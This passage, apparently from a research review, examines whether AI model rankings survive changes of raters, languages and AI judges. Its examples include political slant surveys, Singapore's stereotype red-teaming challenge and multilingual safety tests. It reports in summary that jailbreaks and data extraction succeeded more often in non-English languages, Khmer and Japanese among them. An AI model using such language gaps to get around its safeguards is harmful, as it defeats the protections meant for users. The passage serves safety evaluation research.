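| Model 2 against model 3 | 80% prefer 2 | 80% prefer 2 |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 80% prefer 1 | 80% prefer 3 |

The Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle, so no ranking can represent them. If 51% of voters are English speakers, model 1 beats both rivals overall, and the lottery always picks it. If that share falls by just two percentage points, to 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1. The lottery then picks models 1 and 3 about 49.5% of the time each, and model 2 the remaining 1%.

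Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which maximizes its win rate in the group where that rate is lowest. In the example, it picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. It wins at least 40% of the time against any rival in either language. Always picking model 1 would win only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

For the Arena votes, the ordinary lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro every time. The robust lottery divided its choices among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The researchers also tried the method on HUMAINE votes for 15 models, grouped by the raters' ethnicity. In both datasets, on votes held back for testing, it raised the win rate for the worst-served groups and modestly lowered it for the best-served groups.

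Their evidence that particular pairs of models change places between languages is weaker. They report "reversal rates" of 42% to 47% for the five most divisive pairs on Arena. At the top of the list, English speakers preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Polish, Russian and Chinese speakers preferred Gemini. The comparison rests on 54 English votes and 32 others, of which five were Chinese. The published rate matches the chance that two randomly drawn votes come from language groups with opposite majorities:

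2 × (54 / 86) × (32 / 86) = 0.467

The rate ignores the size of each majority, so a group that splits 9 to 8 counts as much as one that splits 17 to 0. Even if nobody preferred either model in a pair, the English majority would disagree with every other group's majority about one time in eight. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so chance could easily produce five like this. The direction fits Gu's report that Gemini is stronger with non-English users, but confirming a reversal for any one pair would take far more votes.

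### A place near the top for large minorities

*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, keeps the ranking but changes its goal. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. Bradley-Terry puts them in the majority's order, so a user who tries the top three will find a, b and c, the three the minority likes least.

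Their remedy is a rule called local stability. It requires that, for any model left off a list of the top k, no more than 1/k of users prefer that model to every model on the list. The list of a, b and c fails because 40% of users prefer f to all three, and the limit for three models is 33%. Replacing c with f satisfies the rule because the list then includes every user's favourite.

Pooled votes cannot always reveal the problem. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population that gives the same result in every pairwise contest, but everyone's favourite in it is a, b or c. A site can distinguish the two populations only by asking the same person about several pairs. Existing sites are poorly suited to this because about 60% of Showdown's users had voted three times or fewer, and compar:IA keeps only short-term session identifiers.

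The method also has to choose which pairs each user sees, so the researchers could not run it on old Arena votes. Instead, they used those votes to simulate users, with one group for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. When users within a category mostly agreed, the top four and top five of the Bradley-Terry ranking broke the rule. When they disagreed more, only the top five did. The two new methods satisfied the rule for lists of every length. Because the simulated groups represent kinds of prompts rather than kinds of people, the simulation shows that a single ranking can neglect a common use of chatbots, but not whether it neglects a nationality or an age group.

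### What preference votes can show about safety

The people who run these sites do not treat the main rankings as safety rankings. Chiang and colleagues described Arena's ultimate measure as human satisfaction. Scale used Showdown to choose its "People's Favorites" model of 2025, but chose the safest model with separate tests designed to deceive models or provoke harmful answers (Liu, 2025, *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards*). In October 2026 Arena added a separate Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorized actions when models work as agents.

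A model's place on one of these preference rankings is therefore not evidence of whether it is safe or dangerous. Voters may even penalize safe answers, since PRISM's raters gave refusals lower scores and Showdown's voters tend to reject short answers, which refusals usually are. Style control would adjust for a refusal's shortness, but it would do so even when the refusal was unjustified.

The scoring problem does apply to safety rankings. If researchers asked voters which of two answers was less harmful, they would still have to decide whether to correct for the answers' length and formatting, and their decision could change the order of the models. They would need to apply the same corrections to the votes from every pool of raters before attributing a reversal to the raters.

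A public ranking could also hide divisions among its voters. The plain-language summary of *Pluralistic Leaderboards* gives the example of some users who value safety and caution and others who prefer creativity or detail. If 30% of users preferred one cautious model to everything in the top four, local stability would require changing the list, since the limit for four models is 25%. An ordinary preference ranking could leave the cautious model out because most voters wanted something else from a chatbot, not because they judged its answers less safe.

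## Political slant judged by Republicans, Democrats and AI graders

On HUMAINE and the public voting sites, people wrote their own prompts, so two groups could rank the models differently just because they had asked about different things. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford avoided this problem by having Republicans and Democrats judge the same answers. Their raters judged political slant rather than general preference or safety in the usual sense.

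### Ten thousand Americans and 24 models

Westwood's group asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on subjects such as the death penalty, school vouchers and tariffs (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). The group then showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. Raters said which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and gave the direction of any bias. They made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 per person and 7,500 per model.

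A model's slant score is the average of these ratings, and a negative score means a slant towards the Democrats. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17 and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. Raters saw a Democratic slant in o3's answers on 27 of the 30 topics and none on the other three. They saw Gemini's answers as slanted towards the Democrats on six topics, towards the Republicans on three and towards neither on 21. If the scale runs from −1 to +1, o3's score could mean that 32% of ratings called its answers slanted towards the Democrats, 15% towards the Republicans and the rest neither.

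On that assumption, and with about a third of the ratings from each party, the gap between two models would have to differ by roughly 0.05 between Republicans and Democrats to be distinguishable from chance. That is a third of the gap between o3 and Gemini. The study could therefore detect fairly small reversals, which HUMAINE's votes on trust, ethics and safety could not.

### Where the parties agree

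In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. Both parties ranked Elon Musk's xAI second for left slant. Respondents as a whole saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times what they saw in Google's, which had the weakest.

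The researchers later repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that this time xAI's Grok was rated the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant. Republicans again saw more left slant than Democrats did in every model, but Democrats also saw a left slant in three of the five.

The parties thus largely agree on the direction of the slant but disagree about its size. There is less evidence that they rank the models in the same order. Both put xAI second, which suggests some agreement, but they could still order the other seven companies differently. The lab has released its data, so researchers could calculate Kendall's tau between the two parties' full rankings.

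Even if raters put the models in the same order, a pass mark would give different results depending on who rates them. A government agency that bought only models without a perceptible left slant could choose from two of the five based on Democrats' ratings, and probably fewer based on Republicans' ratings.

Republicans and Democrats also each rated the quality of answers slanted toward their own side higher than the other party did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. This shared preference for neutral answers would help explain why raters' party shifted models' rankings by only 1.5 places on average in HUMAINE, although few of the conversations there were about politics.

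### Strictness can reorder a ranking of neutrality

When raters judge harm, a uniformly stricter pool raises every model's score and leaves the order alone. Slant works differently because the best score is in the middle of the scale. Suppose each pool of raters shifts every model's score by the same amount:

perceived slant = slant of the model + shift of the pool

The shift can change which model looks more neutral, but not which looks further left. The table applies three hypothetical shifts to the scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

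| Pool of raters | Shift | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closer to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | −0.05 | −0.22 | −0.07 | Gemini |
| Democrats | +0.05 | −0.12 | +0.03 | Gemini |
| Raters further to the left | +0.15 | −0.02 | +0.13 | o3 |

At a shift of 0.095, the two models are equally far from zero on opposite sides, and any larger shift reverses their order. Republicans and Democrats could agree on the order in 2025 partly because nearly all the models were to the left of either party's neutral point. If some models were to the right of the Democrats' neutral point, the parties could rank them in opposite orders even while agreeing on which model was further left.

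Some newer models do lean in opposite directions, at least when made to choose a candidate. The research studio Convovo asked two of them to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). The prompt forbade hedging, and the companies' consumer apps refused to answer it, so these figures are weak evidence of how slanted the models' ordinary answers would seem.

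### How OpenAI and Anthropic use AI graders

Large surveys are expensive, so developers mostly measure political bias with AI judges. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, each from five political angles. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

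Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. It compared only its own models and reports no results from another company's grader, so the post does not show whether a different grader would have ranked the four models the same way.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) reports a test of six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair requested the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model had helped both sides with equal depth, engagement and evidence. Anthropic also tried other graders.

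The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. The grader therefore did not rank its own developer's models first. Anthropic also measured how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused, and repeated parts of the test with two other graders.

| Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as grader | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
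|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on even-handedness for a pair | 94% | 92% |
| Correlation of models' even-handedness scores | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Correlation for opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Correlation for refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Human graders agreed with one another on only 85% of pairs in a similar test. Anthropic concludes that its results did not depend strongly on the grader. But language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them does not show that their grades are accurate.

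High correlations also don't show that the models kept their ranks. Llama 4's score was so far below the others that it largely determines the correlation. If another grader reversed the order of the top four models, giving Gemini 94% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 97%, and left the other two scores alone, the correlation would still be 0.99. Kendall's tau would be only 0.2, because six of the 15 pairs would have changed order. Anthropic charts each model's scores from GPT-5 but doesn't discuss whether any models changed places. It regards the top four as about equally even-handed, so swaps among them would mean little.

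GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers GPT-5's grades on a sample of 250 prompts, traces the disagreement to two kinds of answer pair. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex, without doing what the user had asked. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed both kinds. A model that often evades political requests would therefore score better with GPT-5 as grader, while one that engages equally with both sides would gain little. This kind of difference between judges can reorder models, as with the DICES raters who objected when a chatbot changed the subject.

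Scores have since risen. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on an automated news site, reports that Anthropic gave three Claude 5.5 models 99% for even-handedness in October 2026. If most leading models score that high, the test can no longer rank them, whoever grades it.

### AI graders against people

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked Grok 4 second of six models for even-handedness, but at about the same time the American public judged Grok the most slanted major model. Both results could be right, because Anthropic tested whether a model would help either side on request, while the survey tested how models answer open questions. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one when a user asks for its view.

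AI graders may also rate slant differently from people. Hall reports that AI ratings of political bias often differed from those of his American raters, and he objects to companies using their own models as judges. Later results are mixed. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average rating of three AI judges correlated at 0.63 with that of three human volunteers across 100 answers. The researchers deliberately chose the kind of answer on which the AI judges agreed least. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) found much closer agreement on 250 news segments, with correlations of about 0.90 to 0.92 for models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Partisan television is probably easier to grade than a chatbot's answers, most of which lean only slightly one way.

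In a Washington Post test, the prompt mattered far more than the judge. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a reporter asked newer models the questions from the 2025 survey, limited their answers to 30 words and coded them by hand. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90%.

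A reply, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, used AI judges to repeat the test on two of the models. One judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same label as the reporter in 178 of 180 cases. The author then changed the prompts.

| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
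| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without questions on fringe positions | 16% | 0% |

The scores fell steeply, but Claude looked more balanced every time. The instructions also matter for the 2025 survey, because its researchers used the same ones with a longer word limit. One instruction mentions an "essay", which may have encouraged one-sided answers, though the reply's evidence for this was within the margin of error. Republicans and Democrats judged the same answers, so the instructions cannot explain the differences between the parties. But they may have made the models look more slanted to both parties than they would in ordinary use.

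### Is slant a safety property?

Some researchers and developers treat political slant as a safety problem. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) interprets partisan bias in six models as a failure of their safety mechanisms, and DICES included political controversy among its safety questions. Slant also matters for government purchasing in the United States. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* explains that an executive order seeks to limit federal purchases to models that show "ideological neutrality".

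Perceived slant can also do harm indirectly. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The conversations corrected misconceptions 28% less when people had first read that the model was biased against their party. People who think a model is biased against them may therefore reject accurate information from it, perhaps including medical or safety advice, although the experiment tested only economic policy.

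The most neutral answer is not always the safest. In 2024 Gemini was asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had done more harm to society, and replied that it was up to each person to decide. Raters looking only for slant might approve of that answer, but raters looking for harm or error should not. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that training models to be harmless and honest tends to make them lean left. If so, a model could rise in a safety ranking while falling in a neutrality ranking.

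The survey's question was also easier to agree on than a question about safety, so agreement between the parties on slant is weak evidence that they would agree on harm. A Democrat and a Republican can both recognize an argument against the death penalty as left-leaning, even if only one of them objects to it. But a rater who calls an answer unsafe has to decide that something is wrong with it.

### Raters outside the United States

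Republicans and Democrats disagree about policy, but they know which party holds which position and judge answers against the same two-party spectrum. People in other countries use different spectrums. Public health insurance for everyone is a left-wing proposal in the United States, but many conservatives in other rich countries support it. Raters there might see no slant in an answer that Republicans and Democrats both place on the left, and this difference could reverse a ranking of models by neutrality.

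Research in Sweden suggests that measured slant could depend heavily on the political reference point. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) compared about 148,000 texts by six models with the positions of the Swedish parliamentary parties. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT, the most one-sided model in the Post's test, stood out for its mostly neutral texts, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. The two tests used different prompts and methods, so the contrast cannot be attributed to the country alone. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that even within Switzerland, models' measured bias depended on whether researchers used a voter questionnaire or referendum questions.

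OpenAI writes that early results show the same main types of bias across regions. That supports using its five categories abroad, but models could show the same types of bias everywhere and still rank differently in each country. The Swedish and Swiss studies changed the political standard, not the raters. A direct test would be to show people in Sweden or Japan the answers from the American survey and check whether they also find Google's models more neutral than OpenAI's.

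## Red teaming in nine Asian countries and joint tests across languages

In the survey of political slant, different raters judged the same answers, but all the raters were American. Two government projects have collected judgments from people in many countries. In late 2024 Singapore had people from nine Asian countries red-team four models, and by February 2025 an international network of AI safety institutes had tested two models in ten languages. Both projects measured safety rather than preference, although the Singapore exercise covered only one kind of harm, biased stereotypes.

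### How an answer came to count as biased

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology met in Singapore for a half-day challenge. They came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) lists the four models tested: Claude 3.5 from Anthropic, Llama 3.1 from Meta, Aya 23 from Cohere, and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore developed for Southeast Asian languages.

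Before the challenge, the experts voted on which biases most concerned them in their own countries. Gender was among the top three in China, India, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, but not in Malaysia or Singapore, where the experts chose race, religion and socio-economic status. Indian experts also chose caste, and South Korean experts physical appearance. Vietnamese experts worried about bias against the young rather than the old. If people in these countries also weigh biases this differently when they judge answers, a model that mostly stereotypes women could rank above one that mostly stereotypes religious minorities in one country and below it in another. But the votes show only what a handful of experts per country most wanted to test.

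Participants chose a model by its code name and wrote to it as an ordinary user would, in English in one part of the challenge and in their regional language in the other. If they got a biased answer within three prompts, they flagged it and explained why. IMDA's staff then decided whether the English answers were harmful, and each country's own annotator did the same for answers in the regional language. Participants earned up to three points for each answer judged harmful, with more points for using fewer prompts.

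One participant asked the model to write a conversation among three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. It named the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif, which are typically Chinese, Indian and Malay names. The participant flagged the answer for matching each ethnic group with a vice stereotypically associated with it. A rater who knew nothing about Singapore would probably have missed the stereotypes.

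Other cases divided even people who knew the culture. A model suggested cities in Bihar for a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner, and a participant flagged the answer for ignoring other regions. IMDA comments that many Indians look for a partner from their own region, so the answer may have been acceptable. Annotators found it hard to sort such answers into "harmful" and "not harmful", and some would have preferred a sliding scale.

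### What the counts measure

In the November challenge, annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 flagged answers as harmful. Participants got 86% of the accepted answers with a single prompt. Annotators also accepted 1,887 of the 3,104 answers flagged online. IMDA breaks down the November results by language and type of bias.

| Type of bias | English: accepted of flagged | Regional languages: accepted of flagged |
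|---|---|---|
| Gender | 103 of 218 (47%) | 245 of 352 (70%) |
| Geography or nationality | 88 of 180 (49%) | 214 of 330 (65%) |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 115 of 207 (56%) | 190 of 298 (64%) |
| Socio-economic status | 67 of 145 (46%) | 186 of 281 (66%) |
| Specific to one country | 35 of 79 (44%) | 92 of 119 (77%) |
| All | 408 of 829 (49%) | 927 of 1,380 (67%) |

The percentages that IMDA calls success rates are shares of the flagged answers, not of all attempts. If a participant holds ten conversations and flags two answers, and annotators accept one, the success rate is 50%, although only one attempt in ten worked. The percentages therefore measure how often annotators agreed with participants more than how often the models failed.

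IMDA's main finding about language is that the figures were higher for regional languages. It takes this as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English, though it cautions that participants' language skills may have played a part. But the annotators also changed with the language, and those from the participants' own countries may have agreed with them more often than IMDA's staff did. That would not explain why participants also flagged far more answers in regional languages (1,380 compared with 829). The rules may have contributed to this difference, because participants in the regional part could reuse their English prompts and earned points for any that failed only in the regional language.

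The ranking of bias types by acceptance rate also changed. Race, religion and ethnicity ranked highest in English and lowest in the regional languages, while country-specific biases went from lowest to highest. The gap between these two types changed by 25 percentage points, or about three standard errors if every flagged answer counts as independent. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because all the answers came from 54 people and this is the most extreme of ten possible comparisons. One plausible explanation is that Indian annotators recognise remarks about caste, and Korean annotators remarks about appearance, more readily than Singaporean officials do. Participants may also have written different prompts in the two parts.

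The report gives no counts by country or model. It says only that acceptance rates were relatively high for Korean, Malay, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, and that results were generally worse outside English, except in Mandarin and Hindi. IMDA's *Stress-testing AI*, an earlier article about the challenge, adds that participants from some countries found it easier to get harmful answers in English than in their own language.

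### Why there is no ranking for each country

Full counts would not have produced a fair ranking either. Each country tested only three of the four models, because IMDA tried to avoid giving a country a model that did not support its language. According to the instructions for participants, no model went to all nine countries. Seven countries tested both models in one pair, while only two tested both models in another. A model could therefore do well overall because it was tested mainly in countries where participants found little bias in any model.

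Of the four models, only SEA-LION officially supported Malay, but Malaysia and Singapore each tested three models in it. The organisers had also checked language support for Llama and Aya on different versions from those that participants tested.

Participants wrote their own prompts, so even two countries with the same three models did not test them in the same way. IMDA acknowledges that the models cannot be compared directly because participants tried different prompts on each one. The scoring may have widened these differences. Participants could choose which of their assigned models to use and earned points for each accepted answer, so someone who found a weak model had a reason to keep returning to it. Bonus points for variety only partly offset this, and a count of harmful answers per model would reflect both how weak the model was and how often participants tested it.

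The industry group Frontier Model Forum cites the challenge as evidence of culture-specific blind spots in AI models. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) also argues that the same output can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another. The Singapore data make this plausible but don't test it, because annotators from different countries never judged the same answer. IMDA plans to turn the prompts into benchmarks, which would make it possible to test every model on the same questions. If annotators from several countries then judged the same answers, the results could show whether the models' rankings differ by country.

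### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues, whose formula for judges' errors appeared earlier, explain when two attack success rates can be compared. Both rates must estimate the same quantity, which requires the same kinds of harmful request, the same number of tries and the same rule for counting a success. The method of judging harm must also be accurate for both systems, or at least its errors must not favour one of them.

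The number of tries matters because each extra try makes a success more likely. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Unequal numbers of tries can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose model A fails on 1% of tries and model B on 2%. One red team tries each request 392 times on A, as in the study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, while another tries each request 50 times on B. The reported rates are 98% for A and 64% for B, so the safer model looks much worse.

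The Singapore challenge meets neither condition. Its figures don't include the number of unflagged attempts, and annotators' standards differed between countries. The same conditions apply to the red-team results that developers publish about their own models.

A different kind of target can remove the need for an annotator's judgment. In the latest round, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. They succeeded only if they obtained a specific hidden text, so no one had to decide whether an answer was harmful. One participant needed more than an hour to get the data from an app in English but got it immediately in Khmer. Raters' strictness cannot explain that difference, although one participant's experience is little evidence about Khmer in general. This approach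 does not work for stereotypes, because someone has to recognise them.

### The same prompts in ten languages

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used translated prompts in its joint test, which made its comparisons much fairer. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and institutes from countries including Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two models whose weights anyone can download, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu (*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

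The institutes produced about 6,000 new translations of prompts from three existing benchmarks. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules or instructions). An AI judge marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether the model had refused. Human annotators then reviewed the answers in their own languages and overruled the AI judge when they disagreed with it.

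The results identify the models only as A and B. Annotators found 85.1% of A's answers acceptable on average across the languages, compared with 73.7% of B's. In every language, the rate was above 80% for A and above 60% for B. Both models generally did slightly worse outside English, but no language fell more than about 10 to 15 percentage points below English.

A was therefore probably the safer model in most languages, though these figures are not enough to rank the two in all ten. B could have beaten A only in a language where it scored above 80%, more than 6 points above its own average. French may be such a language, because both models scored above 90% in it on two of the three benchmarks. The two models resisted jailbreaks at nearly the same rate in Mandarin (65% and 67%), but in Kiswahili they differed by as much as 31 points in some categories.

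The effect of language also varied by category. Resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest area overall, especially outside English. For privacy, however, acceptability rates were lower in English than in other languages, about 8 points below the best other language for model A and about 14 points below for model B. In French, both models did 6 to 8 points better than in English on requests for private information but 8 to 10 points worse at resisting jailbreaks. A ranking that combines all the categories could therefore change with the mix of prompts, even within one language.

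Some Telugu answers counted as harmless because they were irrelevant or made no sense, so a high score did not always mean that a model had recognised a danger. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in both English and Telugu. Model B gives harmful answers to 16% of requests in English. In Telugu, it answers half the requests with nonsense and gives harmful answers to 16% of the rest, so its overall rate is 8%. B would rank below A for safety in English but above it in Telugu, because its Telugu is poor. The annotators had a "not applicable" label, and the institutes recommend adding labels for irrelevant, invented and mixed-language answers, which would help reveal such cases.

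The models often did not answer in the language of the prompt. One responded entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts and to more than three quarters of the Telugu ones. The test therefore measures what happens when people write to a model in these languages, which is what matters to users, but it provides less evidence about the safety of text the models write in them.

### Where the AI judge and the annotators differed

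The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that the AI judge's results looked fairly similar across languages until people reviewed them. In six of the ten languages, the judge and the annotators gave different labels more than 5% of the time.

| Language | Different labels |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

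These percentages seem to include disagreements about whether a model had refused, so they overstate disagreement about harm. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. They disagreed more often about refusals, in 8% of cases on two of the benchmarks. In Farsi, the judge overlooked refusals unless they came at the start of an answer.

The Japanese team published enough detail to check whether replacing the AI judge with human annotators changed the ranking of the two models, which the team calls Model 1 and Model 2. Each model answered 400 prompts from one benchmark, and the judge and the annotators assessed the same answers.

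| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to the AI judge | 41 (10%) | 11 (3%) |
| Unacceptable according to the annotators | 81 (20%) | 30 (8%) |

Model 2 ranks as safer either way. The annotators were much stricter about both models, which changed the scores without changing their order. This is one of the few direct tests of whether a safety ranking survives a change of raters, though it covers only two models, whose scores were far apart.

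The judge flagged 51% of the answers that annotators found unacceptable from Model 1 and 37% of those from Model 2. If two models each gave 15% unacceptable answers and these detection rates held, the judge would flag 7.6% of one model's answers and 5.5% of the other's. The difference in detection rates could be due to chance, since annotators found only 30 unacceptable answers from Model 2. But even a modest bias of this kind could change the ranking of models with close scores.

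Such a bias could plausibly come from answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. These answers were the most common cause of disagreement across the languages. The AI judge often accepted them because of the warning, while annotators rejected them. A model that often gave such answers would therefore rank higher with the judge than with people, while a model that complied without warning would get no such advantage.

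The annotators in Japan could see which model had written each answer and what the judge had decided, so they were not fully independent of the judge. They never overturned a verdict of "unacceptable" in these 800 cases, which may mean that those verdicts were all correct or that seeing them influenced the annotators. The Japanese team recommends hiding both the model's identity and the judge's verdict in future.

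In some languages the judge was too strict instead. Kenyan annotators found that it had marked some safe Kiswahili answers as unsafe. In Farsi, it flagged a ballad about a gunslinger with an Afghan name for endorsing illegal weapons, but it judged the English version, whose hero was called Caleb, differently. Using the same AI judge throughout therefore does not guarantee the same strictness in every language. This affects comparisons between languages more than comparisons between models when the same judge scores both models in the same language.

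The network's next joint test examined AI agents that carry out tasks. It used two AI judges instead of one, and people checked their verdicts. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the second judge gave the institutes another point of reference. A second judge can reveal errors that only one judge makes, but not errors that both make in the same language.

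### Was it the language or the rater?

When a Korean annotator finds more harm in Korean answers than a Singaporean annotator finds in English ones, either the models behaved worse in Korean or the Korean annotator was stricter. To tell which, researchers need the same raters to judge answers in both languages. The invented figures below show how this could work for a ranking.

| Answers and raters | Model A's harmful-answer rate | Model B's harmful-answer rate |
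|---|---|---|
| English answers, English-speaking raters | 10% | 14% |
| The same answers in translation, Korean raters | 13% | 17% |
| Answers to Korean prompts, Korean raters | 20% | 18% |

Only the raters change between the first two rows. The Korean raters are stricter, but they still rank A as safer. B overtakes A in the last row, where the raters stay the same and only the answers change. The ranking reverses because the models behave differently in the two languages, but someone who saw only the first and last rows might conclude that Koreans and English speakers disagree about which model is safer. With other figures, the raters could cause the reversal instead.

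The institutes did not have annotators judge translated answers in this way, but they examined why an English answer and its counterpart in another language had received different verdicts. In more than 80% of these cases, the two answers differed in substance. In the rest, the annotators had judged similar content differently. The Korean team found a similar split for jailbreaking, attributing 127 differences (87%) to the answers and 19 to the annotators. In 98 of the 127 cases, the attempt succeeded only in Korean, and in the other 29 only in English.

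Answers to the same question could differ seriously between languages. When a user asked how to respond to a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms, the English answer advised avoiding the neighbour and contacting the authorities. The Farsi answer was similar in many ways but advised speaking to the neighbour directly. Annotators accepted the English answer and rejected the Farsi one, and there is little reason to think that their cultures caused the difference.

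The remaining cases show how raters can differ even with written guidelines. A French annotator thought an answer about copyright protection was detailed enough to help someone break the law, but the English annotator thought an answer with much the same content was too vague. In Mandarin and English, annotators disagreed about whether a model that repeated a password by accident had revealed it. National law can also matter. The Cantonese annotator judged answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016. A request for its full text, meant to test whether models would infringe copyright, was therefore harmless.

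The 80% figure is good evidence that language mattered more than raters in this test, but it doesn't establish how much raters differ between countries in general. Most prompts concerned privacy, crime and copyright, and the annotators had common instructions for these topics. They would probably disagree more about stereotypes or religious insults. Several languages also had only one annotator, so national standards cannot be separated from personal ones. The four people who reviewed some of the answers in South Korea often disagreed with one another and sometimes changed their own verdicts on a second reading.

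Translation can also change the test. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word meaning "copy". A model that complied in Malay and refused in English might have applied the same standard both times.

The clearest figures on how language affects model rankings come from the Japanese team's jailbreaking results. Whether an attempt worked usually depended on a specific fact, such as whether the answer revealed a password, so raters' values influenced these judgments less than those on other prompts.

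| Share of attempts that succeeded | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 26.3% | 63.7% |
| Model 2 | 23% | 33% |

Model 2 ranked as safer in both languages, but its lead grew from about 3 percentage points in English to 31 in Japanese. The English gap is small enough that chance could have produced it unless the test included well over a thousand attempts per model. Someone choosing between the models on the English results might reasonably have treated them as equals, and so could have picked Model 1, which was nearly twice as vulnerable in Japanese. If Model 1 had been a few points better in English, the same loss of safety in Japanese would have reversed the ranking without any change of raters.

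A test needs more models to show how often language changes their order. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark of 12 South Asian languages, has ten models, which gives 45 pairs to compare in each language. Each model received 6,000 prompts, or 500 per language if they were evenly divided. With harmful-answer rates of about 15%, the gap between two models would have to change by more than 6 percentage points between languages to be distinguishable from chance. The 12 languages form 66 pairs, so there are 2,970 possible comparisons, and about 150 of these would appear significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone.

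## Safety leaderboards scored by AI judges

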